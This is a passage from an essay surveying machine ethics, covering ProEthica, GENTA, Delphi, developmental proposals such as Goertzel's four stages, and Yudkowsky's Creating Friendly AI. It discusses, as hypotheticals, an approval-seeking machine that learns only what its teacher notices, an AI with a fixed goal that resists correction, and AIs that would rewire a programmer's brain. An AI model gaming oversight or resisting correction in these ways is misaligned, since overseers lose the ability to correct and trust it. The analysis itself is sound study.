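The main drawback was the labour of translating every case into the program's language. Language models can now do much of that work. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) describes ProEthica, a system in which a language model extracts the roles, obligations, actions and sequence of events from published opinions, and people review the vocabulary it uses. ProEthica found more of the precedents that boards had cited than a method that compared the opinions' text directly. A structured description of a case therefore still seems useful, even when a computer can read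 the original. However, retrieving a precedent that the board overlooked counts as a mistake under this measure, even if an engineer would have found it useful.

### Whether the program should decide

As Goodall noted, both of McLaren's programs avoid moral judgments and instead give the user information that may help in making one. McLaren chose this deliberately, citing "the ill-defined nature of problem solving in ethics". In his chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), he argued that ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction, that philosophers do not agree on which theory is best, and that any theory needs simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation before a computer can use it. He added that people's moral beliefs are varied, poorly understood and often bound up with religion.

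The Andersons answered that a problem that is ill-defined in general may still be definable within a small domain. They also thought that a decision consistent with earlier ones had some merit, and that people asking for ethical advice would find it useful.

MedEthEx supports the first part of their answer, since it gave a verdict in every case of its one dilemma. But it left the difficult judgments to whoever scored the duties, and McLaren's programs leave the same sort of judgment to a person at the end. The practical difference is that a nurse using MedEthEx may not realize that entering a 1 instead of a 2 settles the case, while an engineer reading two conflicting precedents knows that he still has to choose.

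The second part of the answer is a weaker basis for engineering, because consistency with earlier decisions settles a new case only if someone can tell which earlier decision it resembles. Two precedents may resemble it in different ways. The Victor and Terry comparison shows how easily a program can find arguments on both sides.

McLaren's restraint also has limits. A program that selects which five cases an engineer sees has some influence on the engineer's conclusion, especially if its output also states that public safety may override confidentiality. A list of precedents without a verdict would not help a machine that has to act, such as EthEl.

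### Counting opinions on the web

Rzepka and Araki (2005) also wanted machines that act, in their case robots that do housework. They presented their idea in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* at the first machine ethics symposium. They had started with a talking program, "Mr. Internet", whose personality was to be the average of Japanese internet users. If most users wore jeans and liked beer, so would Mr. Internet. Creating an average personality proved harder than they expected, but they thought average opinion might keep a robot safe.

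Philosophers' rules seemed of little help to a robot working in a kitchen. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm a human, but a robot would first have to identify what counts as harm. Rzepka and Araki proposed that the robot look this up. Their system, GENTA, searches Japanese web pages to estimate how people feel about an object or action and how usual it is.

For the first, it counts how often people write that they like, love, dislike or hate the thing, giving the two stronger words 1.3 times the weight. The published formula is

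Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved).

The fraction must be upside down, because it gives the highest scores to the most hated things, whereas in the text a low score is a sign that something is wrong. Inverting it makes the method work as described. Suppose a search for "cold beer" finds 300 uses of "liked", 100 of "loved", 50 of "disliked" and 10 of "hated". The score is 430/63, or about 6.8. If the counts for "warm beer" are 40, 10, 200 and 50, its score is 53/265, or 0.2. From these scores, a robot could infer that it should put the beer in the fridge.

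The second estimate, usualness, depends on how often a combination of words appears. If something is usual, the robot carries on. If the user says he is cold, the robot checks whether people regard this as bad, looks up what they usually do about it, and proposes something it can do.

Rzepka and Araki knew that context could change a judgment. Most people enjoy sweets, but the mother of a small child may worry about the child's teeth. Escaping is neutral in itself but bad as part of a robbery. They therefore planned to search for exceptions and for typical sequences of events, so that the robot could judge an action by what usually follows it. They used mainly Japanese pages because customs differ between countries, and they expected the robot to follow the customs of its own culture.

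They defended relying on the majority by arguing that people learn to speak without studying grammar, and most behave ethically without studying ethics. They asked whether it might be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few", where the few are the people who would otherwise write the rules. They conceded that the majority is sometimes wrong, for example about the exact height of Mount Everest, which few people know, but thought such errors harmless because they do not affect everyday life.

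The Everest example avoids the difficulty because a false belief about Everest hurts nobody. A common false belief about which people deserve respect can hurt many people, and it may be most common where it does the most damage. Counting also favours whatever people write about most. Rzepka and Araki found about 40.9 times as much on the web about what to do with a cut finger as about what to do when ruling the world, and suggested that a robot could safely ignore very unusual possibilities. Ignoring them might keep a robot from plotting to take over the world, but it might also keep the robot from reacting properly to a rare emergency, when a safety mechanism is most needed.

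The Andersons also objected that users will probably expect better than average conduct from a machine. Rzepka and Araki had come close to making this objection themselves. They planned to test how a simulated robot, alone in a flat, would handle fires and intruders. They wondered whether it would get scared and do nothing, as most people do when they meet a burglar, but they expected it to call the emergency services.

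The objection applies more to usualness than to positiveness. Usualness reflects what people do, or report doing, and people often do less than they should. Positiveness reflects what they approve of, and people can disapprove of lying and still lie. A machine that followed public opinion could therefore behave better than the public, but it would have no way to improve on the opinions themselves.

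With Awad and other colleagues, the Andersons later also proposed asking the public to judge short invented stories in which values conflict, and using machine learning to extract principles from the answers. The principles would state the policy that people's choices implied, and could also guide autonomous systems. This proposal keeps the Andersons' preference for a rule that people can read and dispute, but the public replaces the ethicist as the teacher.

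### Delphi

The largest attempt to learn from the public was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021. Anyone could type in an action or a question and receive a short verdict, such as "it's rude". In *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) described training a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments about everyday situations. The judgments came mostly from paid crowd workers, and many of the situations came from online forums where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

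This removes some of the weaknesses of counting words. Crowd workers had judged descriptions of situations, so the training data recorded moral opinions, not just which words appear together. The model could also handle new combinations of familiar parts. It rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad, without needing that exact case in its training data.

When people checked Delphi's verdicts, they accepted up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger language model without this training. Delphi's score measures agreement with people like those who supplied its examples, on situations like those they had judged. MedEthEx's score on unseen cases was a similar measure, although Delphi covered a much wider range of situations.

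Members of the public soon found verdicts that few of the crowd workers would have given. Delphi labelled a white man walking towards you at night "okay" and a black man doing the same "concerning". Its verdict on an atrocity could change from disapproval to approval if the user added that the act would make everyone happy. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil told the *New York Times* that he had asked Delphi whether he should die to avoid burdening his friends and family, and it had answered that he should.

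These are different kinds of failure. The verdicts on the two men probably reflect prejudice in the text the model learned language from or in the judgments it was trained on, and more opinions from the same sources would not remove it. The answer about atrocities shows that the model had learned how certain phrases usually affect a verdict, but not when they should have no effect. Rzepka and Araki's search for exceptions was meant to address this problem, but people seldom write down exceptions that everyone takes for granted.

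Talat and colleagues (2022) objected to the project itself in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argued that a system that answers moral questions by averaging people's opinions turns a description of what some people think into a ruling on what is right. The Delphi team had called its aim descriptive, but a user who asks whether to do something and is told "You should" is still getting advice.

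In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang et al., 2025), the team more carefully described Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States. They reported that it took limited account of other cultures and was prone to common biases, but judged new situations better than language models without its training. They thought it more useful as one component of a larger AI system than as an authority, and tested a hybrid that combined its judgments with explicit moral rules.

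Delphi's builders also based the project on Rawls's 1951 essay, which had inspired the Andersons. Rawls wanted to start from the considered judgments of competent judges. The Andersons had used ethicists as the judges and Delphi's builders used crowd workers, but Rawls's requirements fall somewhere in between, and neither group necessarily meets them. His judges needed only ordinary intelligence, but they also had to know the relevant facts, be willing to question their own prejudices, and be able to imagine the interests of everyone involved.

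## Proposals to raise a moral machine through stages of development

MedEthEx, Guarini's network and Delphi each learned from judgments that people had already made. Children learn over many years by acting and seeing how others react, and adults expect more of them as they grow. Several writers proposed that a machine could learn morality in a similar way.

### Turing's child machine

The idea goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing thought it might be easier to write a program that simulated a child's mind, and then educate it, than to simulate an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. The machine's teacher would use a punishment signal to make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal to make it more likely to.

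Turing saw that these signals could be only part of the teaching, because a pupil taught by them alone could receive no more information than they carried. He therefore also wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing was thinking of subjects such as chess and English. Allen, Varner and Zinser applied the idea to ethics in their 2000 paper on artificial moral agents, which considered whether a machine could learn morality by association, as children do partly from approval and disapproval. They discussed this as one possible approach and did not build such a machine.

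Turing's point about information is especially important for moral lessons. Suppose a household robot takes a toy from one child, gives it back to the child who owns it, and receives a punishment signal. The robot can't tell whether it was punished for taking the toy, making a child cry, or acting without asking a parent. One sentence of explanation would settle this, but only if the robot already understood a lot about property and feelings.

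### Feedback, evolution and habit

In the approach Wallach described, the designer's main job is to create an environment where the machine can try actions and receive rewards for good ones. He thought the theories of moral development by the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg could serve as models for this education. He also pointed out that engineers might need to educate only one machine, since they could then copy its software or analyse what it had learned.

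Simulated evolution replaces the teacher with a measure of fitness, so more successful programs leave more copies. Turing had also drawn a comparison with evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and he expected the experimenter to work faster. Wallach was interested in simulated evolution because of the theory that evolution may have favoured some moral principles, such as cooperation and fairness, even in simple organisms.

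Peter Danielson's games show how far evolution might take a machine towards morality. Many of them were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Danielson let his programs inspect one another before choosing. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator is more calculating and cooperates only if the other program would otherwise defect.

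| Opponent | Conditional cooperator's score | Reciprocal cooperator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse, and it does better whenever it meets a program that cooperates with everyone. Selection by score therefore favours a program that deals fairly with its equals but exploits those that cooperate unconditionally. Most people would not want a robot like that looking after a trusting patient. A designer could change the scores to penalize exploitation, but would then be using their own moral judgment to decide what evolves.

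A third model was Aristotle's account of virtue, in which people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. On this view, moral education forms a person's character, and the pupil may act well long before being able to explain why.

Teaching virtue suited the hybrid approach that Wallach, Allen and Smit preferred, because the teacher needs some idea of which habits to encourage. Wallach thought that skills learned from the bottom up would fit together more flexibly than skills programmed separately, but he doubted that complex moral faculties could arise this way without technological breakthroughs. Danielson's simulations were run on computers, while the moral education and the machine with Aristotelian habits remained suggestions.

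Wallach and Allen later developed a more detailed proposal with the computer scientist Stan Franklin. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* explains how LIDA, Franklin's model of human cognition, might deal with a moral problem. LIDA works in rapid cycles, in each of which it interprets what it perceives, directs attention to whatever seems most important, and selects an action. Feelings affect what gets attention and what the system learns, so a quick response can come from the bottom up. A harder problem takes many cycles, in which the system proposes an action, raises objections to it and considers alternatives. Parts of LIDA existed as software, but the paper only described how a moral agent based on it could work.

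### Lang's open-ended search

In a 2002 paper written at the University of Wisconsin, Christopher Lang proposed a machine whose moral education would never finish. It would have a goal, such as being just or being moral, and keep searching for better ways to achieve it. Lang called this "quest ethics". The machine would treat every answer as the best one found so far, unlike a machine with fixed rules, which can stop searching once it has found the rule that applies.

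This would keep the machine from being stuck with its first teacher's mistakes if it could recognize a better answer, which is hard. A chess program can search for better moves because the rules of chess determine who wins, but a machine has no comparable rules for deciding which of two actions is more just. If the designer supplies a way of measuring justice, the machine can search only for actions that score well on that measure. If the machine can revise the measure, it needs another standard to judge the revision.

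Lang's proposal was never built, but it had some influence. In *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), a short note written when the paper was republished, Lang said that the paper had been required reading for the first course on machine ethics, at Yale, and that Wallach and Allen had discussed an early version in their book. Readers had since persuaded Lang to drop one of the paper's claims. Lang now thought pessimism about the future morality of learning machines was no more justified than pessimism about the future morality of our own children, and added that the paper might explain why Lang encouraged those at home to work ethics out for themselves.

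Comparing a learning machine to a child is more reassuring than it should be, because people know roughly how children develop but have no such experience with a new kind of machine. Parents rely on that knowledge when they let a child work things out. Nearly all children can feel sympathy and shame and want other people to like them.

### Piaget, Kohlberg and Gilligan

The most detailed plan for raising a moral machine drew on three psychologists. Piaget told children about a boy who accidentally breaks fifteen cups and another who breaks one cup while trying to steal some jam. Younger children tended to think the first boy was naughtier because he had done more damage, while older ones paid more attention to the boys' intentions. Piaget also described how thinking in general develops, from handling objects to reasoning about concrete situations and then about abstract possibilities.

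Kohlberg extended the moral part of this work to adolescents and adults. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg was much more interested in people's reasons than in whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug. He found six stages, grouped in three pairs. In the first pair, people think about punishment and their own advantage; in the second, about other people's approval and the law; and in the third, about the social contract and universal principles.

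Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that his scheme treated justice as the whole of morality. She described another kind of moral thinking, in which a person starts from relationships and considers who needs care. Such a person might ask whether Heinz could talk to the chemist again, and what would happen to his wife if he went to prison.

### Four stages for a learning machine

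Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj combined these theories in a paper for a workshop at AGI-08, a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can learn and reason across many subjects as people do. Goertzel ran Novamente, a company trying to build such a system, and later worked on its open-source successor, OpenCog. The paper's theory had four stages of ethical development, each of which depended on a level of general reasoning. A machine would have to combine Kohlberg's logical judgment with Gilligan's empathy to move beyond childish ethics.

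*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) restates the stages and adds advice for teachers. It has no separate syllabus for each stage, so the teacher's column below matches its general advice to the stage where it fits best.

| Stage | What the machine must be able to do | What the teacher does | Signs that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Act, imitate others and respond to reward and reproach | Shares simple activities with it and shows it what to do | It shows empathy, but erratically, and has no consistent concern for others |
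| Conventional | Reason about concrete situations and form a limited picture of other minds | Keeps to the same rules in its presence and gives reasons for praise and blame | It understands the Golden Rule and fairness, compares its conduct with that of others, and empathizes more reliably with those like itself |
| Mature | Reason abstractly and apply old experience to unfamiliar people | Introduces principles, thought experiments and hard cases | It makes its principles coherent, extends empathy by reasoning, and judges when empathy should guide it |
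| Enlightened | Examine and revise its own deepest beliefs | Has no special lessons to give; the machine learns from experience, reason and contact with others | It has compassion for all sentient beings, accepts moral uncertainty, and watches for its own lapses |

A game character that controls the only charger in a virtual house might behave differently at each stage. In the pre-ethical stage, it sometimes lets another character use the charger, perhaps because the teacher has just praised it for doing so. In the conventional stage, it takes turns and complains when others don't. A mature character might give up its turn to a visitor whose battery drains faster than its own, after working out what it would be like to have so little time. An enlightened one might ask whether it ever had a good reason to control the charger.

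Goertzel and Pitt thought the order of the stages mattered because a machine could not make much use of a lecture on justice before it had learned to share. It could store the sentences but could not connect them to anything it had done or seen. They wanted the teacher to communicate in many ways, including acting out scenes, pointing, demonstrating, and explaining his own goals. If the machine saw the teacher break a rule, it should ask about it, since the apparent inconsistency might reveal an exception it did not know.

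In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel proposed five imperatives that a machine should learn to balance. It should act in ways it would be glad to have others imitate, and on principles that others can understand. Nobody should expect it to follow a principle before it has met many examples of that principle in action. Its principles should be fit to serve as universal laws and should form a coherent system. They thought people should follow the same imperatives towards the machine. They objected to Asimov's law that robots must obey humans, arguing that it amounted to slavery and that a machine that learns by imitation might learn to oppress others by being oppressed itself.

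### How reasoning and empathy would work together

Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*, a chapter written with Bugaj and Pitt, explained how a later design called CogPrime might progress through these stages. CogPrime has one component for logical inference and another for simulating situations. In this design, Kohlberg's stages correspond to increasingly complicated inferences about rights and fairness. Goertzel and his coauthors saw no need to build in a sense of fairness, because they expected a machine with active teachers to learn about fairness the same way it learns about number or mass.

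According to Goertzel and colleagues, the difficult part is choosing which inference to make next, since reasoning about a moral problem can go in many directions. Experience of earlier judgments would help the system choose. When it still could not decide, it would simulate the people involved, which would serve as its empathy. Inference would in turn help empathy. For example, a person who has never been clinically depressed can come closer to understanding someone who has by imagining their own worst mood made several times stronger and lasting for months.

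Learning about fairness may be less like learning about mass than this suggests. A machine can detect an error about a box's mass when it tries to lift the box, but it can detect an error about fairness only if somebody objects, and the people it has treated unfairly may be unable to object.

A machine could also become more dangerous when it reaches the mature stage. Goertzel and colleagues, who described their discussion as exploratory, wrote that only a mind capable of formal ethical reasoning could produce an idea such as torturing people for their own good. It is therefore important to know what kind of maturity a machine has reached.

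### How anyone would know it had advanced

The table describes signs but gives no test or passing score for any of them. Goertzel and Bugaj's companion theory of general reasoning was more concrete, because it analysed particular problems a system should be able to solve at each stage. A teacher could try to do the same for ethics. To check whether a character had reached the conventional stage, for instance, the teacher could leave the room and see whether the character still took turns at the charger.

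That check would matter especially for OpenCog, because Goertzel and Pitt planned to give its goal system an initial bias towards seeking the teacher's approval. The bias makes the machine respond to the teacher's reactions, as a child who wants to please does. But a machine that seeks approval has a reason to learn what the teacher notices, and it could pass every supervised lesson without caring about anyone else.

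Conversation would be a poor test of whether a machine had reached the later stages. Kohlberg could learn from teenagers' reasons because they had usually worked those reasons out or at least come to accept them. A machine that has never had to keep a promise can still talk about universal principles if it was trained on a great deal of philosophy.

The enlightened stage is also in tension with Goertzel and Pitt's recommendation to give an AGI relatively stable top-level goals, so that it would keep pursuing human benefit as it became more capable. Signs of this stage include openness to changing one's deepest ethical beliefs and a thoughtful approach to civil disobedience. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that one top-level goal should be to understand the others better, which would let the machine revise its idea of human benefit while keeping human benefit as a goal. But a large enough revision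 would have much the same effect as replacing the goal, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell whether the machine had become enlightened or its goal system had failed.

### What the researchers built

Novamente's software learned from teachers, but it learned to behave like a pet. The conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008) include a method by Goertzel and colleagues for teaching artificial animals in the online world *Second Life*. The teacher first gives examples of the behaviour, which the program uses to estimate how good its candidate procedures are. The program then tries some of these procedures, and the teacher rewards or discourages the results and can correct the animal while it is moving. The program improves its procedures by small changes or by a form of simulated evolution.

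This is close to Turing's child machine, with demonstrations added to the rewards and punishments. It would suit the first stage of a moral education, when the pupil imitates and responds to reproach, but the lessons had no moral content. Novamente's larger system was still unfinished, and Goertzel said in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* that his account of how its parts would cooperate in a social task was speculative.

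At the same conference, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues presented Eddie, a simulated four-year-old in *Second Life* with one ability that the conventional stage requires: he could reason about beliefs. He reached the same conclusions as human children of that age. Eddie's designers had written the formal theory of mind he used, so he had not developed the ability as a child would.

By 2012 OpenCog was controlling characters in a virtual world. The characters' motivations came from a psychological theory by Dietrich Dörner and included maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen these motivations to make the characters friendly and were still studying how the motivations affected one another. They intended human players to act as moral teachers in the same world, but the four stages were still only a plan.

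### Slow and dangerous lessons

Wallach warned that learning and evolution are slow even in a computer that can run through many generations in a few seconds. Moral education is slower still, because the consequences of a broken promise may take months to appear and a human teacher can supervise only so many lessons. Copying the software of one educated machine would save most of this time, but every copy would inherit the original's misunderstandings.

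Safety is a more serious concern. Children learn not to hit people partly by hitting them, and they do little harm because they are small. A machine strong enough to lift a patient could badly injure someone with its first mistake. Bugaj and Goertzel proposed starting with a machine whose hardware or software capped its intelligence, and thought it irresponsible to build a more powerful one without first experimenting this way. A virtual world provides similar protection, since nobody gets hurt when a game character behaves badly.

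However, lessons from a protected world may not carry over to the real one. Goertzel and Pitt expected to repeat the teaching in every game world and robot body until the machine could work out what the situations had in common. Seeing a character share its charger also does not show how it would act if it had more power than its teacher. Gradual teaching works only if the machine's abilities grow slowly enough for people to keep up, and a seed AI that improved itself within hours would leave no time for it. Bugaj and Goertzel accepted that such a machine would need its ethics in place at launch.

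### Growing up without a child's feelings

Children are born with more built in than Turing suggested when he compared a child's mind to a notebook with many blank pages. Babies respond to faces and voices from the start, and a parent's displeasure hurts a small child before the child understands the reason for it. Goertzel and Pitt traced human empathy to touch between infants and parents, and to the way people's breathing falls into the same rhythm. A program in a game world has none of this. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that copying human motivation into such a different body would not give predictable results. They preferred explicit goals and a mechanism that would represent another person's emotional state whenever the machine perceived it.

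This reply deals with only half of the problem. To act morally, the machine must also give other people's feelings some weight in its decisions, since even a con artist can understand very well what a victim is feeling. In OpenCog, that weight would have to come from the system's goals, which at the time had little to do with ethics.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine needs feelings. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, asked whether artificial systems could respond appropriately to the ethically relevant features of a situation, and argued that living by norms does not seem to require emotions like ours. Wallach saw advantages in a machine without emotions, because much of human morality exists to restrain selfish drives that a machine need not have. He thought that whether a machine needs feelings would depend on its job. A financial program can calculate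 people's welfare without emotional intelligence, while a robot in a home or hospital has to recognize when someone is distressed. The robot could do this without feeling distress itself if its designers had made relieving distress one of its goals. But a developmental approach then loses some of its appeal, because the designers have built in the concern for others that the upbringing was supposed to develop.

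### Disputed evidence for the stages

Psychologists have also questioned the human stages the plan relied on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* discusses controversies over stage theories, including criticism from feminist and critical theory. Gilligan objected partly because Kohlberg's original subjects were all boys. Later reviews found little difference between the scores of men and women with similar education, so the evidence for two distinct moral voices is weaker than Gilligan's early readers supposed. Her point that Kohlberg had left care out of his definition of maturity doesn't depend on men and women scoring differently.

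The higher stages have the least support. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed studies from 27 countries and found Kohlberg's earlier stages almost everywhere, but principled reasoning was rare and hardly ever appeared in traditional villages. This may mean that few people mature fully, or that Kohlberg mistook the outlook of educated city dwellers for maturity. The early stages have problems too. Elliot Turiel and others found that children of three or four already distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, which is hard to explain if small children think only about punishment.

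Goertzel and Bugaj could answer that they were designing a curriculum and did not need an accurate theory of childhood. Schools teach arithmetic before algebra because algebra uses arithmetic, and a machine might likewise need to learn simple cases of sharing before it could understand abstract justice. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it would need evidence from machines, and the psychologists' findings about children would no longer matter much.

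### Later systems

No published system appears to have taken a machine through these four stages. Language models have succeeded at part of the task in a very different way. In *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, Goertzel (2023) found that models such as GPT-4 judged actions well by ordinary moral standards and were fairly good at imagining how people with different outlooks would judge them. He concluded that ethical reasoning was not one of the harder problems in building an AGI.

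Developers do train such models on people's feedback, which resembles Turing's rewards and punishments. But by the time the feedback begins, a model has learned from an enormous amount of adult writing, including moral philosophy. Goertzel and Pitt recommended nearly the reverse order, in which the machine would learn to share before anyone explained justice to it.

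## The programmer as teacher in Creating Friendly AI

Yudkowsky also wanted people to teach an AI while it was young, but he considered it a mistake to picture the AI as a child. He thought an AI would not be selfish or vengeful unless someone built those traits in, and that it would lack the shared background people draw on when they argue about right and wrong. *Creating Friendly AI* therefore gives programmers the job of supplying evidence about what is good to a machine designed to seek that evidence.

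### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the work into problems of content, acquisition and structure. The content problem is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly. The acquisition problem is building an AI that can learn what is good, and the structure problem is building one that wants to learn it. The MedEthEx team worked on the first two and could ignore the third because their program had no goals of its own that a new verdict could conflict with.

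Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably the hardest of the three problems, but that anyone who built an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness would already have solved the general problem of learning. He therefore concentrated on structure. With a good enough structure, the programmers might need no formal theory of ethics. They could answer the AI's questions about real and imaginary decisions, and explain their reasons when it asked. Even a teacher who relied on gut instinct might succeed, though he stressed the "might" because the AI would still need some idea of which lessons to absorb. His own working theory of content was that an AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil people's requests.

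### Programmer affirmations

In this design, Friendliness is the AI's only ultimate goal. The AI values other things only because it predicts they will lead to Friendliness. For example, it improves itself because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. A young AI would miss many of these connections, so the programmers would tell it about them. Yudkowsky called these statements programmer affirmations.

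One of his examples is "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI begins by giving this a probability of 10%. It expects a programmer to type the sentence 90% of the time if it is true, and only once in 10,000 times if it is false. When the sentence appears, Bayes' theorem gives

P(true | statement) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999.

A single sentence has taken the AI from doubt to near certainty. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the numbers, but they show that the result depends most on how rarely the AI expects to hear the sentence when it is false. If the AI expected to hear it in one of every 100 cases where it was false, hearing it would raise the AI's confidence only to 91%.

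The programmers also give the AI its first estimate of how reliable they are. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular, but pointed out that the AI could check the estimate by counting how many of their statements turned out to be true. He therefore insisted on honesty, since exaggeration would gain the programmers nothing. If one in five of the statements they call 99% certain proves false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "80%".

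Curiosity usually leads nowhere, so an AI might give it up after a few disappointments. Yudkowsky's solution was to tell the AI in advance that curiosity succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts, but that a success is very valuable. The AI can then persist as stubbornly as a person with an instinct for exploring. If it starts out 98% confident in what it was told, it will still be 97% confident after 416 failures, and its confidence will not fall to 1% until it has failed 8,483 times.

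*Creating Friendly AI* uses similar arithmetic to replace the rewards and punishments in Turing's proposal. For example, an AI that wants to make a loud noise has watched a thunderstorm through a camera. It is 80% confident that flashes of light cause noise and expects that, if they do, a noise will follow 95% of flashes. When it flashes its monitor and nothing happens, its confidence drops to 17%. After a second failure its confidence drops to about 1%, and it stops trying without a teacher having punished it. The method works well here because only one belief is in question. When a moral lesson goes wrong, several beliefs may be at fault, and the AI will still need someone to explain which.

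Affirmations were meant to be temporary. As the AI gained experience, it would confirm or correct what the programmers had told it, until their word no longer mattered. Ideally, it would understand each point well enough to work it out again if that point were deleted.

### A lesson about traffic

Teaching an AI about its ultimate goal is harder than telling it what leads to that goal. Yudkowsky explained how this teaching might work with a morally neutral example, an AI that controls a city's traffic. Its goal is "Travelness", which the programmers know about but the AI does not yet fully understand. They tell it that getting vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles per hour is Travelly. They say the same of vehicle 4,384 and thousands of others, but never state a general rule.

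The AI treats each of the programmers' statements as evidence about Travelness and looks for what caused them. Thousands of statements would be extremely unlikely to match if each had a separate cause. It is more likely that the programmers have a general idea about vehicles from which all the statements follow.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how quickly such evidence can build up. Suppose the AI considers only two explanations. The first, to which it gives a probability of 1%, is that every vehicle should travel at 40. The second is that each vehicle has its own unrelated speed, with ten speeds equally likely. Each statement that a vehicle should travel at 40 is then ten times as probable under the first explanation as under the second.

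| Statements heard, all "40" | Probability of the general rule | Probability that the next vehicle should travel at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% |

Vehicle 4,145 appears just after a falling refrigerator has hit all the programmers. The AI has never had an instruction about this vehicle, but it can apply the general idea and send it off at 40. Yudkowsky argued that the AI would move the vehicle even if it saw only a 1% chance that the vehicle should move, as long as it saw no reason to keep it still.

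Yudkowsky thought that whether an AI could generalize from examples depended on its design, including how it understood its goal. If it defined Travelness as whatever the programmers say at the moment they say it, it could not use their earlier statements to judge the next vehicle.

The lesson is also easier than most moral ones. If none of the examples involved an ambulance, they fit both "every vehicle at 40" and "every vehicle except ambulances at 40". To choose between these rules, the AI would have to know why the programmers wanted vehicles to travel at 40.

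### The goal as a hypothesis

Yudkowsky described three "semantics", or ways for an AI to interpret what its programmers give it. Under the simplest, external reference semantics, the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a possibly mistaken hypothesis about something outside its own mind.

He compared this with two worse arrangements. An AI might pursue whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness", in which case it could succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. Or it might treat a fixed description as correct by definition, which would prevent cheating but also make the AI resist correction. If it has three goals and the programmers want to remove one, it refuses because it predicts that its future self would pursue only the other two. An AI that thinks its description is only 92% likely to be right can accept the change as new information.

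In one of the imaginary conversations in *Creating Friendly AI*, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he objects, the AI sees no reason to change its goal, because doing so would prevent it from achieving that goal. A second AI has the goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goals. It accepts his objection, then offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied with anything. A better-designed AI first asks whether he really meant copies, and is relieved to learn that he did not.

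Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to ask questions. Suppose Friendliness requires either X or Y, and the AI has a 50% chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90% chance if it asks. Asking is better whichever answer is right, so the AI can recognize that asking is useful before it knows the answer. GenEth suggested further cases to its ethicist because the Andersons had programmed it to, whereas this AI would look for them to achieve its own goal.

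The Bayesian arithmetic is the same as for affirmations. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. If a programmer says it is unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.9% sure that the programmer is right. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises to 95%, because programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

### Learning the reasons behind a judgment

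An AI with only external reference semantics can learn what its programmers think, but not why they think it. Shaper/anchor semantics deal with the reasons. A shaper is anything that helps produce a person's moral views, from an explicit principle such as equality to a habit of thought the person has never put into words.

Yudkowsky imagined someone proposing that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count half as much as other people's. Most listeners would immediately reject this because they would see no reason for the difference. The proposer says that equal treatment would make her unhappy, and the listeners reply that everyone's wishes count equally. She then claims that people with these surnames give 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get. This is a bad argument, but by making it she accepts that unequal treatment must be based on a real difference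 between people. Yudkowsky called the underlying intuition moral symmetry.

An AI that learned only the verdict would know not to discriminate against people whose surnames end in "p", but one that learned the intuition behind it could also reject discrimination by shoe size without an example of it.

Looking for reasons also helps the AI separate values from beliefs about facts. Yudkowsky described a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. An AI taught by a Dexter could learn only that driving on the right is good. If it found the reason, it could keep the concern for safety and check the accident figures itself.

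Yudkowsky expected this method to make the choice of programmer matter less. People usually justify their verdicts by appealing to things their listeners also accept, so two programmers' reasons should be more alike than their verdicts. Two AIs that learned the reasons would then agree more than their teachers did. This is plausible for the Dexters and Sinisters, but the abortion debate that Guarini used is a harder case. Two people can agree that killing is bad and that nobody should have to bear an imposed burden, and still disagree about which matters more. Yudkowsky hoped that deeper shapers would settle such conflicts, but he could not show that they would.

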